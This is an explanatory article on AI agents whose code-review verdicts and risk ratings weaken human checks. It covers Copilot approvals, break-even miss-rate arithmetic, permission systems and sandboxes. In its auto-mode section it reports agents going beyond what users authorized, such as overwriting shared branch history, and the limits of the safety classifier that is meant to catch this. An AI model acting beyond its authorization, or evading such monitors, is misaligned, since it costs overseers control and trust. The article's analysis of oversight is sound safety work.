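# Gating an AI agent's advisory judgments as well as its write actions

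## What an advisory judgment is and how it ends a human check

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Software companies use agents to write code and, increasingly, to assess it. An advisory judgment is an assessment that an agent produces for a person or another system to act on. Examples include code reviews, risk ratings and triage decisions (sorting cases by how much attention they need). A write action is a step that changes something outside the agent's own text, such as editing a file, merging code or sending a message.

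Companies mostly gate write actions, meaning that a rule or a person must allow each one. They usually don't gate a review or a rating, because it changes nothing by itself. But a person who learns that an agent found nothing wrong may stop looking for problems, which removes a check that the gate depended on.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug that logs customers out of a web shop too early. The team keeps its code on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing software, and the developer gives the job to the coding agent in Copilot, GitHub's family of AI tools. The agent works through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model outputs and ordinary software carries out. Some tool calls, such as opening the login file, change nothing. Those that do make changes, such as saving a new version of the file, are called write actions.

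The agent does this work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. Copilot's agents get temporary environments, and GitHub lets administrators set firewall rules for the web addresses they may contact. A permission system around the sandbox uses rules or software to allow, block or ask about each action an agent tries to take. One such rule applies as soon as the agent submits the login fix. Teams on GitHub often attach automatic scripts, called workflows, to their code. These scripts run tests on each change and may have access to passwords and keys. When Copilot submits the change, the scripts wait until a person clicks a button, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Administrators can turn off this wait if they find it too slow.

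The agent has submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the main code. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. Anyone who can read the code can comment, but if the team requires reviews, the change needs a set number of approvals from people with write or admin permission, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains. A formal approval is a recorded sign-off that counts toward that number. The developer who gave Copilot the job can click approve, but GitHub does not count it, so someone else has to approve. Teams can also make merging depend on automated checks, which GitHub's *About protected branches* describes. Owners and administrators can still merge without any approval.

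The login fix therefore needs a colleague. If the team has switched on automatic reviews, Copilot will probably have reviewed the change before the colleague opens it. In August 2026, GitHub extended those reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* put Copilot's share at more than one in five code reviews on the site in March 2026.

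Copilot's review consists of comments on particular lines, each with a severity label, and one overview comment. Since September 1, 2026, the overview has also included an approval assessment, which is Copilot's rating of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment appears in every review but does not on its own count toward the merge requirements (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

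The same release added a separate setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit a formal approval that counts toward merging as a teammate's would. A company can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, and the administrators of a single repository (one project's store of code) can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. This was a change of position. *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, earlier training material from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had called Copilot's role advisory and told developers to rely on people for final sign-off.

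Suppose a team has left the setting off. The colleague has a dozen pull requests waiting, reads "ready" in the overview of this one, glances over the changed lines and clicks approve. GitHub logs a formal approval from a person with write permission, and the fix merges. Copilot has taken no action that the permission system would stop, and the colleague has broken no rule. But if the assessment was the colleague's only real reason for approving, the agent's judgment decided the merge and the person only supplied the permission it needed.

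Turning the approval setting on would at least have made this visible. An administrator would have had to choose it and could have limited it to documentation files, for example. The approval would also appear under Copilot's name. With the setting off, the log shows a human approval whether or not the human checked anything.

Requiring a person to click "approve" is still useful because it leaves a named person answerable, and many reviewers will read the code anyway. Experiments are needed to show how many still do so after seeing an AI's verdict. Many teams are short of time, though. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced a competing review agent, reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic's agent will not approve changes, because "that's still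 a human call". This policy keeps the formal approval with a person but doesn't determine what that person bases it on.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research on aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators who used automated aids missed problems that the aids failed to report and sometimes followed the aids' incorrect advice.

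If someone adds new code after Copilot formally approves a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's. GitHub doesn't describe any such expiry for Copilot's assessment, and Copilot doesn't review the code again unless someone requests it or the team has asked it to review every update. So an assessment of "ready" can stay on the page beside code that Copilot never read.

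### Three degrees of effect

An advisory judgment has the weakest effect when it is only advice for a person to weigh. A team at the UK's Ministry of Justice uses Copilot's reviews this way, at least on paper. Its guide tells developers that Copilot does not replace human code review, security review or testing, and that every pull request must still go through the existing approval process. The agent's comments therefore add to the human check without removing any of it. GitHub's approval assessment is formally advice too, since GitHub lets the reader decide how to act on it.

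Other advice determines who looks at something, or how closely, before anyone has looked. For example, a team might have an agent rate the risk of each change, then send high-risk changes to two reviewers and low-risk ones to one. GitHub already lets teams vary the number of reviewers by file path. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. If the number depended on an agent's rating instead, a mistaken "low risk" would remove a reviewer, and the remaining reviewer might not know that a second review was due.

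A milder version is already commercially available. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a release note of November 17, introduced a mode called Adaptive, in which Copilot assesses the complexity and risk of a change and then chooses how thoroughly to review it. In GitHub's examples, a documentation update may need only the cheapest tier, Lite, while a change to login logic benefits from the most thorough one, Max. Adaptive sets the level of the machine's effort, and each review shows the tier Copilot picked.

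The choice of tier affects how many issues get through. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reported GitHub's estimates that Lite, with four AI reviewers, caught 57% of issues and that Max, with eight, caught 67%. GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the gap is approximate. The median review cost $0.19 on Lite and $7.90 on Max, about forty times as much, which gives any team a reason to welcome a low risk rating.

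Triage can go further and close a case. An agent that sorts security alerts might mark one as "no action", which removes it from the queue, so nobody opens it. Copilot does something similar on a small scale with its own code review comments. When a developer pushes a commit (a saved set of changes) that addresses a comment, Copilot now marks the comment as resolved. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), users can rely on the open comments to see what still needs attention. If Copilot wrongly accepts a partial fix, the comment is no longer on the list that people work from, and although someone could still find and reopen it, nothing prompts them to.

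Advice becomes binding when a rule or another system acts on it without a person deciding in between. Copilot's formal approval is binding in this sense where administrators have enabled it. If a repository requires one approval, Copilot's is enough, and no human review is needed. If it requires two, Copilot can supply only one, and a person must supply the other. Because of the file-path limits, Copilot's approval may be binding for documentation but only advisory for payment code. Meta also automates review, using its own system, RADAR.

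These degrees describe how people and software use a judgment, and you cannot tell from its wording which one applies. A careful reviewer may ignore "ready to approve", or a team may merge a change solely because of it. A team can also move from the first to the second without changing a setting, if its reviewers get into the habit of following the agent's assessment. To find out where it stands, the team would have to ask how often its reviewers reject a change that the agent rated as ready, and whether they would have noticed a problem if the agent had been wrong.

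### All-clears and flags

Some advisory judgments are flags, which are judgments that more checking is needed, such as a comment warning of a bug. Others are all-clears, which are judgments that less is needed, such as "looks ready", "low risk" or "no action". A wrong flag tends to prompt the check that exposes it, while a wrong all-clear tends to prevent that check.

GitHub's engineers gave a worked example in a post of November 30, 2026, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Three AI reviewers examine a change to an online product catalogue. All three find that a time limit uses the wrong units. Two of them find that renaming a product leaves the old name in temporary storage. One warns that a missing product will crash the application, which is wrong, because a different file already handles that case. Copilot's Lite tier filters such findings by vote, and the threshold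 decides which errors remain:

| Votes needed to show a finding | Real bugs shown | False alarms shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of one, the developer reads the false alarm and spends a few minutes opening the other file and seeing that the code is fine. With a threshold of three, the review leaves out the renaming bug, so the developer has no particular reason to open the file.

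False alarms also cause harm. According to GitHub's post, if an AI reviewer misses real bugs, "nobody trusts its silence", and if it buries them in false alarms, nobody reads its comments. Someone who has stopped reading the comments will overlook the correct ones too, so enough bad flags can have the same result as a miss. Outside software, a flag may also do direct harm, for instance when police stop a person because a system rated them dangerous.

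An agent can give an all-clear without writing one. In Microsoft's Visual Studio, a program for writing code, a review that finds nothing ends with a message that Copilot did not comment on any files. Anthropic reported that its agent had findings on 31% of changes under 50 lines, which leaves about 69% with none. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is good evidence about the flags, but it doesn't measure defects in the changes without findings, because engineers can only mark findings that exist. Anthropic also described a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The agent flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. Without the flag, the change would probably have had the quick approval that such changes normally get.

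The relevant measure for all-clears is the miss rate, the share of defective cases that a reviewer fails to flag. The catch rate is the share it does flag. GitHub's estimates imply that Copilot misses 43% of real issues on the Lite tier, 39% on Balanced, and 33% on Max. These are shares of issues, many of them minor, so they do not measure how often a "ready" assessment is wrong.

They may also be too low. According to its post, GitHub estimates the catch rate by comparing Copilot's comments with the issues that other agents or people identified, so a defect that nobody found is not counted. So if people review less carefully because Copilot's reviews look good, they will find fewer of the defects it missed, and its measured catch rate will rise even though the agent has not improved.

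An all-clear is also less specific than a flag about what it covers. A flag points to a line of code, while "Ready to approve" seems to apply to the whole pull request, even though GitHub excludes some file types from Copilot's review, including files that list a program's dependencies. The overview comment names the skipped files, but a reader may not read that far. GitHub also warns that Copilot may not spot every problem and advises adding a human review.

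Since November 2026, users have been able to give the overview a thumbs-down and select disagreement with the approval assessment as the reason, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a release note of November 6. To report a wrong "ready" this way, someone first has to check the change and find the fault.

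## When a wrong all-clear costs more than a wrong edit

A wrong all-clear lets a defect through only if people check less because of it. So a team cannot tell from an agent's miss rate alone whether automatic reviews make its code safer. The team also needs to know how many defects its own reviewers catch with no advice, after an all-clear, and after a flag.

### Counting the defects that escape

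*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) calculates the chance of missing a cancer in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. The calculation adds the radiologist's chance of missing a cancer that the software marked to the chance of missing one that it didn't, weighting each by how often that situation arises.

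The same sum works for code review. Let m be the agent's miss rate. Let h0 be the share of defects that people catch without advice, h1 the share they catch after an all-clear, and hf the share they catch after a flag. With the agent, the share of defects that escape is

m(1 − h1) + (1 − m)(1 − hf)

and without it the share is 1 − h0. The term with h1 covers defects that both the agent and the people missed. The term with hf covers defects that the agent flagged but people let through anyway, perhaps because they took the warning for a false alarm. Only a flag about the defect itself counts. If a change leaks passwords and the agent comments on a variable name, that is a miss.

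Researchers who study alarms have separate words for the habits behind h1 and hf. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true sign that nothing is wrong. Compliance means acting on an alarm. A reviewer who fixes every bug the agent points out may still never look at a change it cleared.

Setting the two shares equal and solving for m gives the break-even miss rate, above which the team would do better with no agent:

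m* = (hf − h0) / (hf − h1)

If people check cleared changes as well as they did before, h1 equals h0 and the break-even rate is 100%. Even a poor agent then does no harm, as long as its flags help. The further h1 falls below h0, the better the agent has to be to break even.

In this invented example, a team receives 1,000 changes, 100 of which have a defect. Without an agent, reviewers catch 60% of the defects, so 40 escape. They catch 95% of the defects in changes that an agent flags. The table shows how many defects escape with two agents and three levels of human checking.

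| Agent's miss rate | People check cleared changes as before (h1 = 0.60) | People check half as well (h1 = 0.30) | People nearly stop (h1 = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 |

The better agent helps in every column, but the team loses about 60% of the benefit if people nearly stop checking what it clears. If they check the weaker agent's clearances just as little, 50 defects escape, ten more than with no agent. The break-even miss rate in the last column is 0.35 / 0.90, or about 39%. GitHub's estimates of Copilot's miss rate range from 33% to 43%, on either side of break-even, though a real team's break-even would differ with its human catch rates.

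Good reviewers have more to lose. Break-even drops to about 17% if people catch 80% of defects unaided, and rises to 61% if they catch only 40%. In the 80% case, even the better agent makes the team worse once people nearly stop checking. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, describe this pattern in earlier studies of spell-checkers and breast screening, where a tool's misses sometimes harmed the more able users most. They suggest this is because weaker users would have missed those targets anyway. They also argue that an alerting tool should be judged by its effect on the user's final decision, since tuning the tool as if it decided alone can make that decision worse.

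The formula treats m and h1 as independent, but they probably move together. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. Suppose an agent misses 40% of defects and reviewers, who know its faults, catch 40% of what it misses, so 27 defects escape. If the team upgrades to the agent that misses 28% and the reviewers nearly stop checking, 30.2 escape.

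Keeping ordinary review for unflagged cases makes the outcome depend less on the agent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance program. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable payment errors, down from 80% in the main scenario, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with AI-only review, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

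### One bad edit and one bad habit

If the agent writes a defective change and a person reviews it without advice, the defect has a 40% chance of getting through at the example's rates. If a reviewing agent wrongly clears the same change and the person nearly stops checking, the chance rises to 95%.

The larger difference is that a bad edit affects one change, while a habit of trusting all-clears affects every change the agent clears. In the example, the better agent clears 28 defective changes and, if it raises no false alarms, all 900 sound ones. If reviewers' catch rate on those 928 changes drops from 60% to 5%, they let through about 15 more defects. An agent would have to write almost 40 extra defective changes that go through ordinary review to do as much damage.

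The habit is also easy to keep, because 97% of the cleared changes are fine and the missed defects may go unnoticed for a long time. But it weakens the gate on write actions, because the required approval now comes from someone who catches only 5% of the defects in cleared changes.

This comparison assumes that the bad edit waits in a pull request. A bad edit does more harm than a wrong all-clear when it takes effect immediately, when nobody reviews it or when nobody can undo it. An agent that deletes a customer database with no backup, or emails medical records to the wrong address, does more damage than fifteen cosmetic bugs, and does it before any reviewer sees the action. The comparison is therefore no reason to relax the controls on dangerous write actions. It does suggest that a team has its priorities wrong if it gates every small edit in a sandbox but doesn't gate "ready to approve"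 at all.

An all-clear can also have irreversible effects. If the change under review will delete old records once it goes live, wrongly calling it ready is as serious as deleting the records.

### Formal and real authority

An agent with no permission to change anything can still determine what changes. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this kind of effective control over decisions real authority, and distinguishes it from formal authority, the right to decide.

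In their model, a principal (such as a boss) and an agent (a subordinate, not an AI) must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. Each decides how much effort to put into finding out which are good. The principal can always overrule the agent, but this only helps if she has learned enough to choose better. If she hasn't, she "optimally rubber-stamps" the agent's proposal, because picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

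Deferring to the agent makes sense for the principal because their interests partly coincide. Aghion and Tirole define congruence as the fraction of her best payoff that the principal can expect from the agent's favorite project. Let a be the congruence, e the probability that the agent is informed and B the principal's best payoff. The marginal value to the principal of raising her own probability of being informed is then (1 − ae)B, and she investigates until the burden of further effort exceeds that value. With a at 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value from 0.55B to 0.19B. The principal therefore investigates less when the agent is better informed, even if she is neither lazy nor deceived.

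Overload and urgency have the same effect. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and a short deadline leads to a cursory investigation. A colleague with a dozen pull requests waiting is probably both overloaded and rushed.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort, from soft information, which it can't verify. A flag that names a line and a bug is fairly hard, since a reviewer can open the file and look. "Ready to approve" is soft, because verifying it means doing the review again. In a footnote, they consider a case where one project would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. If information is hard, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out that project. A code reviewer with little time could similarly refuse to approve a change without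 its test results.

Removing an AI agent's write access takes away its formal authority but may leave its real authority untouched, because real authority depends on what the approver knows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. Aghion and Tirole suggest how often superiors overrule a subordinate as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

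The analogy is limited because the agent in these models recommends what suits it, whereas a reviewing agent can mislead people simply by being wrong. The models also assume that the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. A reviewer who doesn't know the agent's miss rate on this kind of change can't work out how much to defer, and so may be guessing rather than making the model's optimal choice.

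### When the misses are not spread evenly

The escape formula weights all defects equally. Suppose that 10 of the team's 100 defects are severe, and that the better agent's 28 misses include 7 of them. If people nearly stop checking cleared changes, total escapes still fall from 40 to 30.2, but severe escapes rise from 4 to 6.8. A team that tracked only total escapes would conclude that its reviews had improved. It should apply the break-even test to each class of defect separately. The agent's miss rate on severe defects is 70%, far above the 39% limit.

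Misses can also cluster on the cases people find hard. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed a British study in which 50 readers examined 180 sets of breast X-rays, once with marking software and once without. The software made no significant difference on average. But it tended to miss the same cancers that unaided readers missed, so it gave readers the least help with the hardest cases.

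They then ran a follow-up with many cancers that the software had missed. On cancer cases where the software had placed no marks, readers using it caught 33%, while an equivalent group without it caught 54%. The authors hesitate to call this complacency because that would blame the reader. Some readers may have noticed an ambiguous area and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless.

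Careful checking helps less when people and the agent tend to miss the same defects. Suppose that, of the 28 defects the agent misses in the coding example, unaided people would catch only 30%. Then 23 defects escape instead of 14.8, even if everyone checks as hard as before. The habit of trusting all-clears also adds fewer escapes, about 7 rather than 15, because people would have caught fewer of these defects anyway. Strigini and colleagues represent the overlap in the detection step by adding a covariance term to the product of the human and machine miss rates. The term is zero if people and the machine fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same cases.

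When AI also writes the code, the reviewer may miss the same defects as the author. For example, a model that overlooks an edge case while writing a function may overlook it again in review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the joint miss rate of two correlated models approaches the miss rate of either one alone, not the product of their rates. If each model missed 30% of defects, 9% would get past both if their misses were independent, and 30% if their misses overlapped completely.

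Experiments suggest that the overlap is partial. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's without running the code. GPT-5.5's drafts failed on 33 problems. Its own review repaired 21 of those failures and broke 6 working solutions, while Claude Opus 4.7's review repaired 26 and broke 5. Claude's drafts failed on only 10 problems. Its own review repaired 3 and broke 3, while GPT-5.5's review repaired 3 and broke 13, so a different model is not necessarily a better reviewer.

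Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-generated programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a different one found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

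Outside code review, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often two models judging the same claims were wrong together. Both models accepted the same 13.3% of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 1 means they always err together. This overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose. So a miss rate measured on human-written bugs probably underestimates how often an agent misses bugs in code its own model wrote.

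### When checking less is the right choice

A reviewer who spends less time on cleared changes may be making a good decision. In the example, reviewing all 1,000 changes without an agent finds 60 defects, or one for every 17 changes. Reviewing the 928 changes that the better agent cleared, with equal care, finds one for every 55. If the team has another 928 changes that would otherwise go unchecked, and 10% of them have defects, as in the original set, the same effort there finds about 56 defects. Trusting the all-clears means missing 15. The team catches many more defects overall, provided that such a backlog exists and the reviewers spend the saved time on it.

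Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modeled a decision-maker with limited attention who receives advice from a machine. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023) summarizes their finding that the advice always improves accuracy, though it often requires more mental effort from the person. This can be reconciled with the break-even result, because a person who knows how reliable the machine is can give its verdict the right weight, or none. Advice makes things worse only if someone misjudges it, or if one person saves the time and another bears the consequences of the defects.

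*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who may misjudge how often an AI succeeds. The worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects, checking and correcting the AI's attempt at each one. To illustrate with their formulas, suppose each project takes one unit of time to set up, and one further unit of checking repairs 63% of the AI's failures. If the AI succeeds on 26% of attempts and the worker knows this, the number of successful projects rises by 17%, because the worker spends less time checking each project and completes more of them. If the worker believes the AI succeeds half the time, not checking at all seems best, and the number of successful projects falls 18% below what the worker could have achieved alone.

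Qi and Wang value a failed project at zero, which suits a wasted draft better than a security hole. In this example, even the worker who judges the AI correctly produces nearly 50% more failed projects than before. If each failure does damage, that damage may outweigh the extra output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar point about review agencies: if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. It also notes that human inspectors are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones, so h1 may fall even among people who try hard.

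*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team's work as a queue for human attention. In the model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and if review plus the expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. As the queue grows, reviewers rationally raise the level of risk at which they check an output, so they check least when the team is busiest.

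That decline could be abrupt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check financial figures in AI-written drafts, and its prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either every line or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where those costs broke even. People may be less consistent, but a gradual improvement in an agent could still take a team from checking nearly everything to checking almost nothing.

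*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. Paying reviewers for accurate results doesn't easily fix this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI gets better. A reviewer's effort affects the result only when the AI is wrong, so if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 10%, the bonus has to be about ten times as large to give the same incentive.

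## What permission systems and sandboxes check, and what they let through

Suppose the team behind the login fix has built its own reviewing agent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent can read the repository and comment on pull requests, but it can't edit, approve or merge anything. It reads the fix and writes, "This change looks ready." In most setups no control stops that sentence, though each control lets it through for a different reason.

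### Cheap reads and guarded writes

Companies usually decide what to gate by asking whether an action reads or writes. As a baseline, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets read-only operations run without a person, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages. Academic work draws a similar distinction. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest that a read-only step may need no interruption, while a step that changes something may need confirmation first. They think agents worsen the old problem of overreliance because an agent "does not merely recommend" but can also act.

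In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Permission systems usually let reads through because people can ignore a bad one. Chi, in *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, a post from a company that sells such controls, counts an action as a read if closing a browser tab would undo it. By that test, an agent that looks at the wrong week of a calendar has done no harm. But the test considers only what the agent reads, not what it then tells a developer, and closing the tab doesn't undo an all-clear that the developer has already believed.

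Lists of agent actions tend to leave out advice as well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 538 tools that agents can call and labeled them by type: reading, creating, modifying, deleting, sending, spending, running code, controlling physical things and handling credentials, plus a catch-all. Under this scheme, telling someone "This change looks ready" counts as sending, like any other message. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also focuses mainly on actions outside an agent's intended scope and on access to sensitive data in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

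Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, consider agents that only advise and recommend an approval gate for them, noting "human decides". This recommendation treats the person's decision as the safeguard and barely addresses how the advice might affect it. In their hospital example, which goes further, an agent suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs care, and a second step critiques the suggestion. The critique leans toward rating patients as more urgent, because sending a critical patient to the waiting room is far worse than overrating a patient's urgency. This makes the agent less likely to underrate a critical patient, but the check runs inside the agent, not in the permission system.

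### What rules and sandboxes inspect

The simplest permission systems compare each tool call with lists of patterns. In an example from Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, the deny list covers commands that run with administrator rights, the allow list covers any tool whose name starts with "read_", and the ask list covers pushing code to a shared repository, which requires a person's approval. Docker's software checks the lists in that order.

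The reviewing agent's file reads match an allow rule. Posting its comment also takes a tool call, which the team has probably allowed in advance, since approving every comment by hand would remove most of the convenience. If the team chooses "ask" instead, a developer sees the text before it is posted. But the developer only has to decide whether the agent may post the comment, which is much easier than deciding whether the login fix works.

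Anthropic's permission checks begin when Claude requests a tool, but the agent may not need a tool to deliver its verdict. If it prints the verdict in the developer's terminal, no permission rule applies.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, permission modes determine whether Claude asks before an action, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. Huang and Zhou describe sandboxes as nested layers that limit, in order, the process, files, the network, calls to outside services, and spending. Each layer limits the damage an unexpected action can do.

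A sandbox has to let the reviewing agent contact GitHub, or the agent could neither fetch the pull request nor comment on it. A typical network rule checks only the address, so it allows a comment that says "looks ready" as well as one that says "this has a bug". The software developer Simon Willison still has a good reason to prefer sandboxes to AI-based checks. He points out in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that they restrict files and connections deterministically, so the same attempt always gets the same result. That makes them reliable at stopping an agent from deleting the wrong folder. But the colleague who reads the comment and merges the fix works outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't restrict what they do.

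### Auto mode's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a trial with paid testers, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

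An action goes through up to three steps. Claude Code first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. If no rule applies, it allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter, with instructions to block when in doubt, first decides whether to block the action. If it would, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

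Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an early version. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the full system missed 17%. The sample is small, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so the 17% figure is only a rough guide. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the history of a shared branch.

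What the classifier receives matters even more for advisory judgments. For each action under review, Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except for lookups such as file reads. Anthropic leaves out file contents because they might contain hostile instructions, and Claude's own prose because Claude might use it to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Leaving both out seems to help, since the classifier did worse on the cases where Claude had overstepped when they were included.

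If the reviewing agent posts its comment through a shell command, the classifier can read "This change looks ready" but not the code it describes. It can judge whether the user asked for a review and whether the comment leaks a password, but it can't judge whether the change is ready. If the agent gives its verdict in an ordinary reply, the classifier doesn't receive it at all, because Claude Code removes Claude's prose from the classifier's input.

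The classifier's default rules do cover some comments and several other steps around a pull request:

| What Claude tries to do | Auto mode's default |
|---|---|
| Merge a pull request that no human has approved | Block |
| Approve its own pull request | Block |
| Turn off automated checks | Block |
| Post a comment that gives an order to a bot, such as "/merge" | Block |
| Post sensitive details on a public repository without the user's authorization | Block |
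| Push code to the repository's default branch | Allow, subject to the repository's own protections |
| Post a comment that a change looks ready | No rule listed |

Anthropic therefore treats a comment as consequential when software will act on it. For example, a bot that reads the comment "/merge" will merge the code. A tired colleague who reads "looks ready" may merge it almost as reliably, but the list has no entry for comments like that.

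According to Anthropic, the classifier reviews messages that Claude sends to other agents. When Claude hands part of a task to a subagent, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work and final report before Claude reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top. Anthropic describes no similar step for a report that Claude gives to a person. However, Anthropic designed this check to catch hijacked subagents, so an honest mistake in a code review might well pass it.

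Some users have added their own gates. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses auto mode for all his coding. He turns it off when Claude reviews a pull request for him, and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people.

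With both habits, the agent's output goes through a person before it reaches the reader. This helps more with flags than with all-clears, because an all-clear is much harder to verify.

### Controls on untrusted data

Several newer designs deal with prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email, web page or file for instructions. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the company must have another reliable way to validate them.

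If the login fix comes from an outside contractor and the repository is private, the reviewing agent has A and B. Whether it also has C is unclear, because its comment changes the pull request page but goes only to the team. In Meta's example, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and private mail satisfies the rule if it can send new mail only to trusted recipients. The agent's teammates are presumably trusted too, which suggests that the rule lets "looks ready" reach them without approval.

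Meta acknowledges the omission, warning that the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes or hallucinations. It counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That label suits a bad restaurant recommendation, but it fits a code reviewer badly because the response is the agent's whole contribution. Meta also concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

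Information-flow control tracks data more closely by labeling each piece, typically with one label for how secret it is and one for how far to trust it. Anything the agent produces inherits the most restrictive labels of whatever went into it. If the agent reads a trusted style guide and the contractor's untrusted code, its comment counts as untrusted. The system checks the labels before each tool call. It might block an email whose recipient was determined by untrusted data, or a call that would send secret data outside the company.

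Salerno and colleagues describe one such design, by Kravchenko and colleagues, which checks a tool call against the security policy before it runs and verifies the result before the agent sees it. It can also process untrusted data in a disposable side branch that returns only a validated, structured result, so the main agent never reads the raw text.

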